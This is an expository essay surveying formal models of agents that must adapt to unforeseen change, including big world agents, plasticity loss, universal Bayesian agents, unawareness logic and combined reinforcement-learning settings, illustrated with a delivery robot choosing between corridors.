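Most formal work represents a big world by giving the agent an explicit limit, such as a cap on its memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such limits can be arbitrary and may hide the benefits of making agents larger. They instead place the agent inside the environment, which is a computation that can simulate any algorithm and applies the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its eight neighbours. Patterns of cells can carry out any computation, and an agent is one such pattern. It occupies a finite part of the grid, so it is always smaller than its world.

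Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call *interactivity*. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) the length when the program is also given *y*. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Behaviour here includes the agent's observations and actions. An agent that always takes the same action in an unchanging world has low interactivity, because a short program can produce its future with or without the past. An agent whose actions and observations are all coin tosses also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't shorten the description of its future. But if an agent's first thousand actions look like coin tosses and it then repeats them exactly, the past shortens the description of the next thousand by about a thousand bits.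 High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

No general method can compute K, so the researchers use prediction errors instead. They measure interactivity as the difference between the errors of a frozen predictor and those of one that keeps learning. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this difference is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

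The second half of that result comes largely from the objective. If the predictor stops learning, it is identical to the frozen one, so the difference between them is zero. The proof therefore does not show that every agent in a big world should keep learning, whatever its goal. For example, a delivery robot is rewarded for delivering parcels, and a fixed policy might do that well in a quiet building.

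The experiment had no outside world, so the agent observed only its own actions. It had to produce sequences that a continually learning predictor could predict but a frozen one could not. Lewandowski and colleagues tried two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear design, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, did not collapse and produced a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to the linear networks increased their interactivity a lot, while widening the layers increased it only slightly.

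This is a useful warning about nonlinear networks, since most modern AI systems use them. It has little bearing on the gate, which comes from someone else, because all the change in the experiment came from the agent's own learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but the experiment does not test this.

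### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The tracking robot above keeps three numbers, one for each action, and can always revise them. A neural network, however, may gradually lose the ability to revise what it has learned, even though its training algorithm is still running. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed that loss of plasticity could be severe. Earlier work had found a related problem in reinforcement learning, where what an agent learned early on could harm its later learning. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, continually resets selected parts of the network during ordinary training. It solved the problem in their image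 experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement learning test. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

The cause is still under study. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on inactive units and on changes in the curvature of the training error. An algorithm with a constant step size may still fail to adapt after a few years of use. A network that responded quickly to obstructions in its first month might respond slowly to a gate in its thirtieth, so a test on a newly trained network gives someone choosing an agent only weak evidence that it will keep adapting.

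A language model's weights are usually fixed after deployment, but it can respond to new text in its prompt, and some systems also let it keep notes between sessions. Whether such a system is still learning depends on the basis, as in the corridor example. If each policy in the basis is a setting of the weights, the model stopped learning when training ended. If each policy is a way of answering the current message without any notes, the system can keep switching policies as long as the notes keep changing. Notes could help a robot controlled by a language model, because it can record the lesson "the long corridor traps robots" after one accident. Updating the weights during use could store lessons that don't fit in the notes, but would risk loss of plasticity and forgetting.

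### Adaptation, forgetting and novelty

Research on continual learning often treats these three as parts of a single challenge. The first two are closely connected for an agent with limited memory, because once its memory is full, it has to drop something old to take in something new. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski et al., 2024) considers an agent that has to predict what it will observe, and proves that its long-run error is the sum of two parts. One is forgetting, which is information about the future that the agent once had and then dropped. The other is implasticity, which is information about the future that the agent failed to take in from a new observation.

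This definition does not count all lost memories as forgetting. If the owner demolishes the short corridor, the robot loses nothing by forgetting how often it was obstructed. Khetarpal and colleagues give an example where forgetting is harmful, an automated taxi that meets different traffic in the morning, at lunchtime and in the evening. If it learns only from current traffic, it may have become worse at handling the morning rush by the next morning. The taxi therefore has to remember earlier traffic, even though it may never meet a new kind.

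Novelty is a separate problem because perfect memory does not remove it. The ten-year timetable surprises a robot only because the robot cannot store it, but the gate would surprise even a robot that remembered every trip it had made. Kumar and colleagues similarly distinguish worlds that keep supplying new information even to an agent with unlimited memory from worlds that do so only because the agent's memory is limited. They prefer the second kind for research on continual learning because it better matches the idea of a small agent in a big world. This is sensible for studying memory, but it excludes worlds that keep producing things no record of the past would have revealed.

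Many existing tests are of the first kind, but their novelty is narrow. In Permuted MNIST, for example, a network classifies images of handwritten digits, and each new task shuffles the pixels in a different order. Each order is new even to a network that retains what it learned from all the earlier ones, but the researchers decided in advance that every change would be another shuffle and that the answer would always be one of the same ten digits.

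## Whether a larger formal setting can contain any future

Once the owner has installed the gate, the robot's maker can add it to any of the settings above. She can put a "trapped" state in the MDP, include gate days in the task distribution, or lower the long corridor's worst case to −50. So for every change there is some setting that represents it, but this is of little use because she has to know about the change before she can choose the setting.

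A much stronger claim, which has serious mathematical support, is that one formal setting can represent every change in advance and still guide an agent's choices. If that claim is true, the harsher form of the complaint by Lehman and colleagues, that the formalisms rule out the unknown future by axiom, would be false.

### Environments without a list of states

The best candidate is the *history-based environment*, which does away with the list of states. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) defines such an environment as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far, plus the agent's latest action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The designer fixes the possible actions, observations and rewards but does not have to list the situations the world can be in. The paper gives the example of a chatbot.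 A conversation never returns to an earlier state, so a method that learns by revisiting states does not work there.

The gate is easy to describe as a history-based environment. The rule "The long corridor gives 4 on trips 1 to 2,999 and −50 from trip 3,000" describes that corridor completely, with no "trapped" state. An owner who builds something new after every tenth complaint can be described this way too, as long as some program could compute the probabilities.

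The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it needs a starting weight for each. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to assign such weights in the 1960s, for an observer who only makes predictions. Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. Every computable environment ν gets a weight that depends on K(ν), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

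w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

Cohen and colleagues use a slightly steeper version. An environment whose program is 30 bits longer than another's starts with about a billionth of the other's weight. The agent predicts by averaging over all the environments with these weights, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

A robot built like this would start with most of its weight on simple environments, such as one where the long corridor always gives 4. An environment where a gate appears on trip 3,000 takes more bits to describe, so it starts with a tiny but nonzero weight. When the first −50 arrives, Bayes' rule eliminates every environment that ruled it out and shifts the weight to those that allowed it. The robot then has a sensible belief about the corridor, whereas the meta-learned robot's update divided zero by zero.

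Such an agent can be badly surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and its program is K bits long, so its starting weight is about 2^(−K). Each time the agent gives the actual outcome a probability below one half, the update more than doubles that weight. The weight cannot exceed 1, so this can happen only about K times, no matter how many inventions the world contains.

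This is a good answer to the objection that formal settings exclude the unknown by axiom, because the environment family now includes every computable way the robot's actions could lead to observations and rewards. By the definitions used here, a computable change is qualitative only if it doesn't fit the robot's actions, observations and rewards.

### What the interface leaves out

That exception can be large. As with a fixed set of levers, a robot with three actions cannot enter a third corridor. If the lowest reward on the maker's list is −10, the robot cannot register a loss of 50. If a leaking pipe in the short corridor slowly ruins the parcels, but the reward depends only on arrival, no history the robot could have would reveal the damage.

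The maker can widen the interface by giving the robot motor commands and a camera. Driving into a new corridor is then a new sequence of existing actions, and a gate appears as a new pattern of pixels. This covers most changes to the building, but not new equipment that someone later bolts to the robot.

A wider interface does not help the robot avoid the gate the first time. The programs for a gate in the long corridor and a gate in the short one differ mainly in the corridor's name, so they start with similar weights. Each lowers the expected reward of its corridor by about the same tiny amount, so the robot chooses as it would have without them. The universal mixture therefore has the same weakness as setting aside five per cent for "something else".

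The limit on surprises can also be too high to be reassuring. A program that simulates a building and its owner might need millions of bits, and the limit would then allow millions of surprises. Most might be harmless, but a surprise that wastes a second counts the same as one that loses the robot.

### How the starting weights can mislead an agent

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the theory does not specify a correct one. Switching languages changes all the lengths by at most a fixed amount. For an observer who only makes predictions, enough data will outweigh that amount. An agent that acts is worse off because it gets data only about what it tries.

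Suppose the obstruction probability *p* stays at 0.4, so the short corridor averages 2 per trip and the long one gives 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, using the short corridor forever is worth 20 and using the long one forever is worth 40. Suppose also that the chosen language makes it very easy to write "the long corridor destroys robots", so that this possibility starts with a probability of 30 per cent. If it were true, a robot that entered the long corridor would lose 50 and earn nothing afterwards. Trying the long corridor is then worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50 = 13, which is less than 20, so the robot uses the short corridor. Its trips there reveal nothing about the long one, so the 30 per cent never changes. If the long corridor is in fact harmless, the robot forgoes 2 per trip forever. The robot avoids the long corridor in this way whenever the starting probability is above about 22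 per cent.

The problem extends beyond strange languages. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. It follows, contrary to Hutter's earlier conjecture, that no Bayesian agent with a fixed set of starting weights can do well in the long run in every computable environment.

### Optimality in the limit

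Two definitions make "do well in the long run" precise. Let V\* be the discounted reward that the best policy for the true environment would earn from the agent's present position, and let V be what the agent's own policy would earn from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if the gap V\* − V shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero in every one, which allows it to make serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

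Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable way of discounting, no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their proof uses two worlds. In the first, the action "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0, so a strongly optimal policy must at some point give up long runs of "down". The second world is identical until that time, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" pay 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it keeps earning ½. They write in their discussion that once an agent stops exploring, the environment can change without the agent discovering the difference.

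Cohen and colleagues found a way around this by letting the agent choose at random whether to explore. A robot that explores on trip *t* with probability 1/*t* makes only about 14 exploratory trips in its first million, yet it never permanently stops exploring. Their agent, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more, and it sometimes follows an experimental plan for many steps in a row. They prove that Inq is strongly optimal, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. The proof requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent does not become ever more far-sighted as it ages. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that even weak optimality is impossible under one method of discounting that makes the horizon keep growing.

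Inq's guarantee covers every invention that a computable world could produce, but it does not specify when the agent will be nearly optimal. Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate version in simple grids, where the agent had to find a cell that dispensed rewards, which is a weak test of unforeseen change. The agent did about as well as two other exploring agents on a 10 × 10 grid and better than one of them on a 20 × 20 grid.

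### Mistakes that end the experiment

V\* and V both start from the agent's current situation, so neither counts the reward that its earlier actions have put out of reach. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent could enter an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal, because the best policy could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about an agent that destroys itself on its first step and receives 0 reward from then on.

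Exploration makes this danger worse. Suppose the gate destroys the robot instead of trapping it, and the robot enters the long corridor on trip *t* with probability 1/*t*. A robot that has survived 1,000 trips has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to trip 10,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. Inq's rate of exploration depends on what it expects to learn, so its chances of survival would differ. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that the problem is general, because an agent must try everything to be optimal in the limit across such a large class, and some of what it tries may destroy it.

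The robot that gave the long corridor a 30 per cent chance of being deadly was too cautious, whereas an asymptotically optimal robot is reckless in any building with a deadly corridor. Which robot does better depends on how common deadly corridors are, and the theory cannot determine that.

### Why nobody can build the ideal agent

Neither AIXI nor Inq is computable, and Lattimore and Hutter show why. For any policy that a program can carry out, they construct an environment that runs the program to determine its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The environment is computable because the policy is. The policy receives no reward in it, while the best policy receives 1 at every step. In the robot's building, this would be someone who runs a copy of the robot's software and blocks whichever corridor it is about to enter.

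Choosing at random helps only a little. The environment can reward whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take, which limits the policy to half the available reward on average. Cohen and colleagues confirm that the impossibility also holds for computable policies that use randomness.

Lattimore and Hutter do not consider this fatal, because the hostile environment is roughly as complex as the policy it defeats and the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial. But they warn that an environment that is itself a learning agent could lead to an unlimited arms race in complexity. A robot that shares its building with increasingly clever cleaning machines might be in that position.

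A designer can restore computability by shrinking the class of environments. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that Inq would be computable if it considered only a finite list of environments. The designer would then choose which futures to include, as she did with a task distribution or an uncertainty set.

### Why unawareness is not a small probability

The universal agent gives every computable possibility some weight, so it overlooks nothing within that class. People and the machines they build do overlook possibilities. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether the usual economic model of knowledge can describe someone who has not thought of something. They mention a person having a house built who does not foresee that city rules might forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that the rules forbid it, but it would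 be absurd to say that he knows he does not know.

The usual model has a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event E is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that E is true, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ before an event means all the states outside it. Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms.

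| Axiom | In symbols | If the robot's maker is unaware of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) lies inside both ¬K(E) and ¬K(¬K(E)) | She does not know there is a gate, and does not know that she does not know |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) is empty | She cannot know that she is unaware of the gate in particular |
| AU introspection | U(E) lies inside U(U(E)) | She is also unaware of being unaware of it |

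Economists usually add *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that a person always knows whatever is true in every state. These four assumptions together imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything. With ⊆ for "lies inside" and ∅ for the empty set, the proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Suppose the maker is unaware of the gate. By AU introspection, she is unaware of her unawareness. By plausibility, she therefore does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of the gate. But by KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of the gate" is true in every state in Ω. By necessitation, she knows anything that is true in every state, so she must know this too, which is a contradiction.

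Dropping necessitation helps little if the model keeps monotonicity, another common assumption, under which a person who knows E also knows everything that E implies. The axioms then allow her to be unaware of something only in states where she knows nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues found a small model that satisfies the axioms without either assumption, but they rejected it because they think anyone who is aware of a statement should at least know an obvious tautology about it, such as "either there is a gate or there isn't". If the model must also meet this condition, anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

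*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) denies that Dekel and colleagues established their result. It separates three notions of awareness and finds reason to doubt the standard model for only one of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a person who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so one cannot use necessitation to refute the model. He also offers a revised model that leaves room for unawareness. He is right that necessitation is suspect here, although the other two arguments for the result do not rely on it. The title of the 1998 paper is probably too sweeping, but the paper's diagnosis is helpful whichever side is right.

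The diagnosis is that states in the usual model serve both as the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and as the descriptions that the person in the model has in mind. An economist can write a model that contains the gate and describes a maker who has not thought of it. The maker cannot hold that model as her own view, because anyone who has its list of states in mind has thought of the gate. Likewise, a robot whose planner works through a list that includes "trapped" has not overlooked that state. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a formal setting from containing the gate, but it is a problem for a designer who wants the same list of states to be complete and to represent the view of an agent that has overlooked something.

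### Models with more than one vocabulary

Dekel and colleagues themselves sketched a repair that adds subjective states in which some statements are neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a fuller version for several people, replacing the single set of states with many separate sets, ordered in a lattice from poorer to richer vocabularies.

In the robot's building, one set of states might cover only whether the short corridor is clear, which gives two states. A richer set also covers whether the long corridor has a gate, which gives four. Leaving out the gate turns each of the four into one of the original two. When the true state is "clear, with a gate", the maker may think only in terms of the poorer set, where "there is a gate" is neither true nor false. She can then know every tautology expressible in her own vocabulary without knowing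 any about gates, so the contradiction disappears. Heifetz and colleagues report that their model satisfies strong properties of knowledge and all the conditions on unawareness proposed by then. A survey by Schipper covers several alternatives, including a generalised standard model by Modica and Rustichini and a product model by Li.

Burkhard Schipper has also studied games of discovery, in which playing the game can change the players' view of it. Each player starts with their own, possibly incomplete, version of the game. If an opponent does something that was not in that version, the player adds it and plays the enlarged game next time. For example, the robot whose model did not include a cleaning machine parking at the junction would add this action after seeing it once, and staying at the dock would become its best policy. Schipper proved that sensible play can always lead to a game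 in which the players discover nothing further, though they may remain unaware of actions that nobody takes.

These models are an advance in describing how people with different views of the world deal with one another. They are less useful to the robot's maker, because somebody has to write the richest vocabulary in the lattice or the full version of the game. The maker cannot do this for herself, although an economist can do it for an imagined maker.

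### Probabilities after a discovery

When someone discovers a new possibility, her old probabilities don't cover it, and Bayes' rule cannot add it. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one.

Suppose the maker thought the short corridor was clear with probability 0.6 and obstructed with probability 0.4. She then learns that it might contain a gate, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities become 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so a clear corridor is still 1.5 times as likely as an obstructed one.

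This is a reasonable default when the discovery is irrelevant to the old possibilities. It would be wrong if, for instance, she learned that gates are common only in buildings with heavy traffic, because she should then also think an obstruction is more likely than before.

The theory does not determine the 0.2, and the decision can depend entirely on it. Suppose the long corridor is closed for repairs, so the robot must choose between the short corridor and the dock. Before the discovery, the short corridor's expected reward was 2. If the gate has probability δ and brings a loss of 50, the expected reward becomes 2(1 − δ) − 50δ, or 2 − 52δ. At δ = 0.2 this is −8.4. The robot should go out if δ is below about 3.8 per cent and stay at the dock if it is above, but reverse Bayesianism does not determine which is the case.

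### A decision process that adds states

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* applies the idea of growing awareness to reinforcement learning. Its agent begins with a list of known states and adds each new state it reaches. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, each starting from the same known state.

For each known state and action, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward and an upper bound on that reward. The upper bound is the estimate plus a bonus, which is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. In a known state, the agent takes the action with the highest upper bound, so it tends to try actions that might turn out well. If it reaches a state that isn't on its list, it takes the action with the highest average estimate over the known states. At the end of the episode, the agent adds the new state to its list, with starting values equal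 to the averages over the known states, and ordinary learning continues.

With S states in total, A actions and T episodes, the paper proves that with high probability the total regret grows no faster than

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Every term grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The last term is the price of unawareness, since the algorithm on which the method builds has only the other two. The paper describes the bound as matching the best methods that know all the states, but the match holds only when H is no larger than A/S, which requires more actions than states in any problem with several steps. With 10 steps, 100 states and 3 actions, the last term is about 18 times the first.

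The starting values depend on what the paper calls the homeland condition, which is that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state. If the agent knows three states worth 8, 4 and 0, a new state starts at their average, 4.

| True value of the new state | Starting value | Error | What is likely to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 54 too high | The agent may return, but its estimate falls as bad results arrive |
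| 15 | 4 | 11 too low | The homeland condition fails, and the agent may neglect a state better than any it knows |

An agent that explores by upper bounds can correct an estimate that is too high, because acting on it produces evidence against it. An estimate that is too low may discourage the visits that would correct it, although the bonus for untried actions works against this. The method therefore suits a world where unknown places are mostly worse than home and the agent can bear the losses from visiting them. The loss of 50 may be much larger than the missed gain of 11, but in the proof only the missed gain counts as a threat to the assumptions.

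The paper also assumes that every action in every state has at least a small chance of leading to every other state. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, that chance must be about 0.4 per cent at each step. A robot that stays at its dock would have to end up in the gate about once every 250 steps. This assumption guarantees that the agent discovers every state within √T episodes, or 100 here. It also rules out permanent traps.

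This model improves on the plain MDP because the designer does not have to name the unknown states. But the sets of states and actions are still finite and fixed, and the formula for the exploration bonus contains S, the total number of states. Overestimating S would do little harm, since it appears inside a logarithm. A more important limit is that the transition probabilities also stay the same from one episode to the next. The model fits a gate that has always stood in a part of the building the robot hasn't visited. If the owner installs a new gate in a corridor the robot already knows, the transition probabilities change and the proof no longer applies.

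### Whether anyone could list the possibilities

Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2012 that the problem is more fundamental than a designer's lack of imagination. Lehman and colleagues cite their paper to support the view that nobody can fully anticipate an open world. Longo and colleagues argue that physicists first fix the space of possible states, such as the positions and momenta of particles, and then look for laws governing movement within it. They argue that biology has no such fixed space because its relevant variables are things like organs and their functions, and evolution keeps producing new ones.

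One of their examples is the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that helps fish control their depth and probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once it existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside it. Before swim bladders existed, they argue, nobody could have put "lives in swim bladders" on a list of possible ways of life. They say the same of the uses of a screwdriver, which can open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or do indefinitely many other things.

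An obvious reply is that a physical description already contains all of this. A fish with a swim bladder is an arrangement of atoms, and so is a gate. A list of every possible arrangement would include both, even if nobody had names for them. Lattimore and Hutter reason similarly when they consider only computable environments, since they assume that the universe is computable, perhaps with some random noise. In the simulated universe where Lewandowski and colleagues placed their agent, a fixed local rule can likewise produce patterns nobody foresaw.

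If physics has a fixed space of states, the reply answers the claim that no description could include the new possibilities. It is weaker against the claim that nobody could have picked them out. Suppose a robot's camera produces 64-by-64-pixel images in 256 shades of grey. By choosing that camera, the maker has in effect listed all of its roughly 10^9864 possible images. Some of them show a gate in the long corridor, but the list does not mark those images as dangerous, or even as showing the same thing.

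Longo, Montévil and Kauffman therefore have a stronger case about useful descriptions than about possible ones. An agent needs to know which differences between situations matter for what it is trying to do, and a list of atoms or pixels doesn't specify this. The robot can learn it from training, from the weights and rewards its maker chose, or from going through the gate.

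## Whether progress on the separate settings adds up

Each of the four settings helps the robot with something the others don't cover, such as recognising a busy day or revising its conclusions after an accident. An obvious plan is to make progress on each setting separately and then combine the results.

Clune (2019) described a general version of this plan in *AI-GAs* and called it the manual AI approach. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody later combines them into a single very complex machine. Clune thinks most of the field follows this plan without saying so, because most papers introduce or refine one block. His partial list has dozens of blocks, including efficient continual learning, remedies for forgetting, causal reasoning and interaction among agents.

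He expects combining the blocks to be extremely hard. There are many ways to fit them together, and a block that works well with some may fail with others. A machine with 50 blocks has 1,225 pairs of blocks that could interfere with each other, and each block may itself be a network that nobody fully understands. The notable combinations he cites joined about six to thirteen blocks.

Lehman and colleagues cite Clune when they question whether progress on the separate settings will add up, but their doubt differs from his. Clune worries that people will not manage to build the combined machine, and he suggests that it might take something like an Apollo programme. More staff and money might address that worry, but not Lehman and colleagues' worry that the finished machine would still lack what it needs for an unknown future.

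### What joining two settings adds

Combining settings does bring gains. The meta-learned robot depended on its maker's estimate of how many days are busy. Robust meta-learning, which treats the task distribution itself as uncertain, can remove some of that dependence. The rule of trying the short corridor once and then committing earns an average of 76.4 on a quiet day and 12 on a busy one, while always taking the long corridor earns 40 on both. If the maker knows only that between 40 and 55 per cent of days are busy, the rule's worst-case average is 41, so the robot should still choose it over the long corridor. If the share could be as high as 60 per cent, the worst case drops to 37.8 and the robot should stick to the long corridor.

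Other pairs of settings can be joined similarly. A robust game could leave the cleaning machine's effects uncertain within a range, and continual meta-learning could let the mixture of quiet and busy days drift over the year. The joint environment family contains every combination of whatever the separate families let vary. Three settings with ten variants each cover 30 cases separately but 1,000 together, including a busy morning on which the cleaning machine also behaves differently. Joining settings can also turn a qualitative change into a quantitative one. A machine that chooses its corridor strategically is a new kind of actor for the plain MDP, but a family that includes games already covers such actors.

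The joint family still doesn't include the gate. If every state in the family consists of the robot's position, the kind of day and the machine's position, no combination of these produces a "trapped" state. This follows almost directly from the definition of a family, but it is easy to forget when a developer describes an agent as meta-learned, robust, multi-agent and continual.

### Several settings as one problem

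A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent's observations may not reveal the whole state. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that several branches of reinforcement learning are special cases of the POMDP. The branches differ mainly in what is hidden and in how the objective treats the possible values of what is hidden.

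| Branch | What is usually hidden | Changes within an episode? | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard POMDPs | Part of the state, affecting rewards and transitions | Yes | Average |
| Meta-learning | Something that affects rewards | No | Average |
| Robust reinforcement learning | Something that affects transitions | Usually not | Worst case |
| Generalisation | Something that affects transitions, with new values in testing | Usually not | Average |

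Let *h* be the hidden part, and let R(π, *h*) be the expected discounted reward of policy π when the hidden part is *h*. The two objectives are

average case: max over π of E[R(π, *h*)]

worst case: max over π of min over *h* of R(π, *h*).

For the robot, *h* might be the kind of day. The average then gives the meta-learned policy, and the minimum gives the robust one.

Because the branches share a structure, one method can serve several of them. Ni and colleagues trained a recurrent network of the kind RL² uses and carefully adjusted its design. The network roughly matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 test environments. In a robustness test with a simulated running animal, it did better on its worst tasks than a method that directly optimised for the worst case, even though it was trained on average performance. Ni and colleagues argue that treating robust problems as POMDPs lets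 an agent use memory to identify the hidden part during an episode.

This is good evidence that progress can add up, because better memory helped with several problems at once. It also suggests that the list of settings makes the field's coverage look wider than it is. In both objectives, *h* can take only the values that the designer's starting distribution allows, and reducing the settings to a single problem does not remove that limit.

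*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes why other learning agents are harder to include. When one member of a team changes its policy, its teammate experiences different situations and rewards. The teammate's learning then changes what the first member experiences. A designer can put the teammate's learning into *h*, but only by specifying how the teammate learns.

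### Assumptions that survive

A combination of settings can drop an assumption that only some of them make, but it will normally keep any assumption they all share. Lehman and colleagues discuss several assumptions common to most of reinforcement learning.

Discounting can make a large but distant loss count for almost nothing. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the robot's way of taking corners would ruin its motor in 1,000 trips, at a loss of 10,000, the robot would count that today as a loss of about 0.43, less than it earns on one trip down the long corridor. A γ of 0.999 would raise the weight to 0.37, but Lehman and colleagues note that values closer to 1 can slow learning by making the agent's estimates noisier. Some algorithms maximise average reward per step instead. For theoretical reasons, these often assume that the agent can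 recover from any mistake, which may not hold for an agent that could meet a destructive gate.

Most training also divides experience into episodes that are assumed to be independent. In a real building, today's trips affect tomorrow's, because the robot's motors wear unevenly and it starts each trip wherever it ended the last one. Continual learning can drop the independence assumption, but combining it with ordinary meta-learning brings the assumption back between tasks, because meta-learning usually draws each task independently and resets the agent's memory before the next one.

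Expected value is harder to remove. Robust methods and games take a minimum over environments or opponents, but they still average over luck within each one. Suppose a maker sells 100 robots that share a policy, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50 tomorrow. The maker's expected loss is 50. If a shared weakness instead creates a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail together, the expected loss is still 50, but the maker now has a 1 per cent chance of losing 5,000 at once. Training that judges each robot separately cannot distinguish these cases. Lehman and colleagues give as examples self-driving cars that all fail in the same rare weather and copies of a language model that all fall for the same trick.

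The designer also has to write the reward function, or a procedure for learning it, before deployment. An agent with every ability described so far would still ignore the leaking pipe that ruins its parcels, because its reward depends only on arrival.

A designer could change any of these assumptions, but only after noticing the problem it causes. She could, for example, give the robots a shared reward that penalises simultaneous failures, or let customers report damaged parcels, which the robot would count as losses.

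### Goals that conflict

Even within a family that everyone accepts, the settings can lead to opposite actions. A meta-learned robot explores because exploring raises its average score, while a worst-case robot avoids exploring because it lowers the score on the worst kind of day. The maker could compromise by giving weight *w* to the worst kind of day and 1 − *w* to the average day. With half the days busy, always taking the long corridor scores 40 at every *w*. Trying the short corridor once and committing scores 44.2 − 32.2*w*, which is higher only if *w* is below about 0.13. Neither setting gives her a way to choose *w*. Making a worst-case set wider and smoother can also remove the benefit of learning, as Grand-Clément's example of the two uncertain actions showed.

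Remembering and adapting conflict in a similar way. Suppose the robot estimates the short corridor's reward from experience while *p* stays at 0.4. Each trip gives either 10 or −10, and the true average is 2. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate is typically off by about 0.7, but after a sudden change it needs 69 trips to move halfway to the new average. With a step size of 0.5, it moves halfway after one trip, but is typically off by 5.7 even without a change. That error is much larger than the difference of 2 between the corridors, so the robot would keep picking the wrong one.

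An agent might learn to adjust the step size, which reduces the conflict. It still needs evidence about how often the world changes, and a new kind of change may occur at a different rate.

### The case that the parts add up

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a programme of work for the following five to ten years. It differs usefully from the building-blocks plan by making continual learning and meta-learning part of all twelve steps, so researchers do not solve them separately and join them at the end. The agent's initial design is as simple and general as possible. According to Pilarski's (2022) summary on his website, agents must learn continually to cope with change and plan with a learned model of the world to adapt quickly.

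This order reduces Clune's problem of interference, because each new part has to work in an agent that is already learning continually. It does not guarantee success, and *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* itself says that the word "roadmap" understates the uncertainty and suggests too straight a path. A learned model could also help the robot with the gate, but only once the robot has some evidence that the gate exists.

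*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect progress on the separate settings to add up. A causal model records which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of an outside change to one of them. The paper proves that an agent that can make good decisions under a large enough range of changes must have learned such a model, whatever its architecture or training.

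The robot shows how the proof works. Suppose *p* is 0.4, so the robot takes the long corridor. An experimenter then clears the short corridor by force on a share *q* of trips, and tells the robot what *q* is but not when it will happen. The short corridor's expected reward becomes

10 − 20 × 0.4 × (1 − *q*),

which reaches 4 when *q* is 0.25. An onlooker who sees the robot switch corridors at that point can work backwards and find that *p* is 0.4 without looking inside the robot. Richens and Everitt use switching points of this kind to reconstruct the whole causal model, including variables the agent never observes directly.

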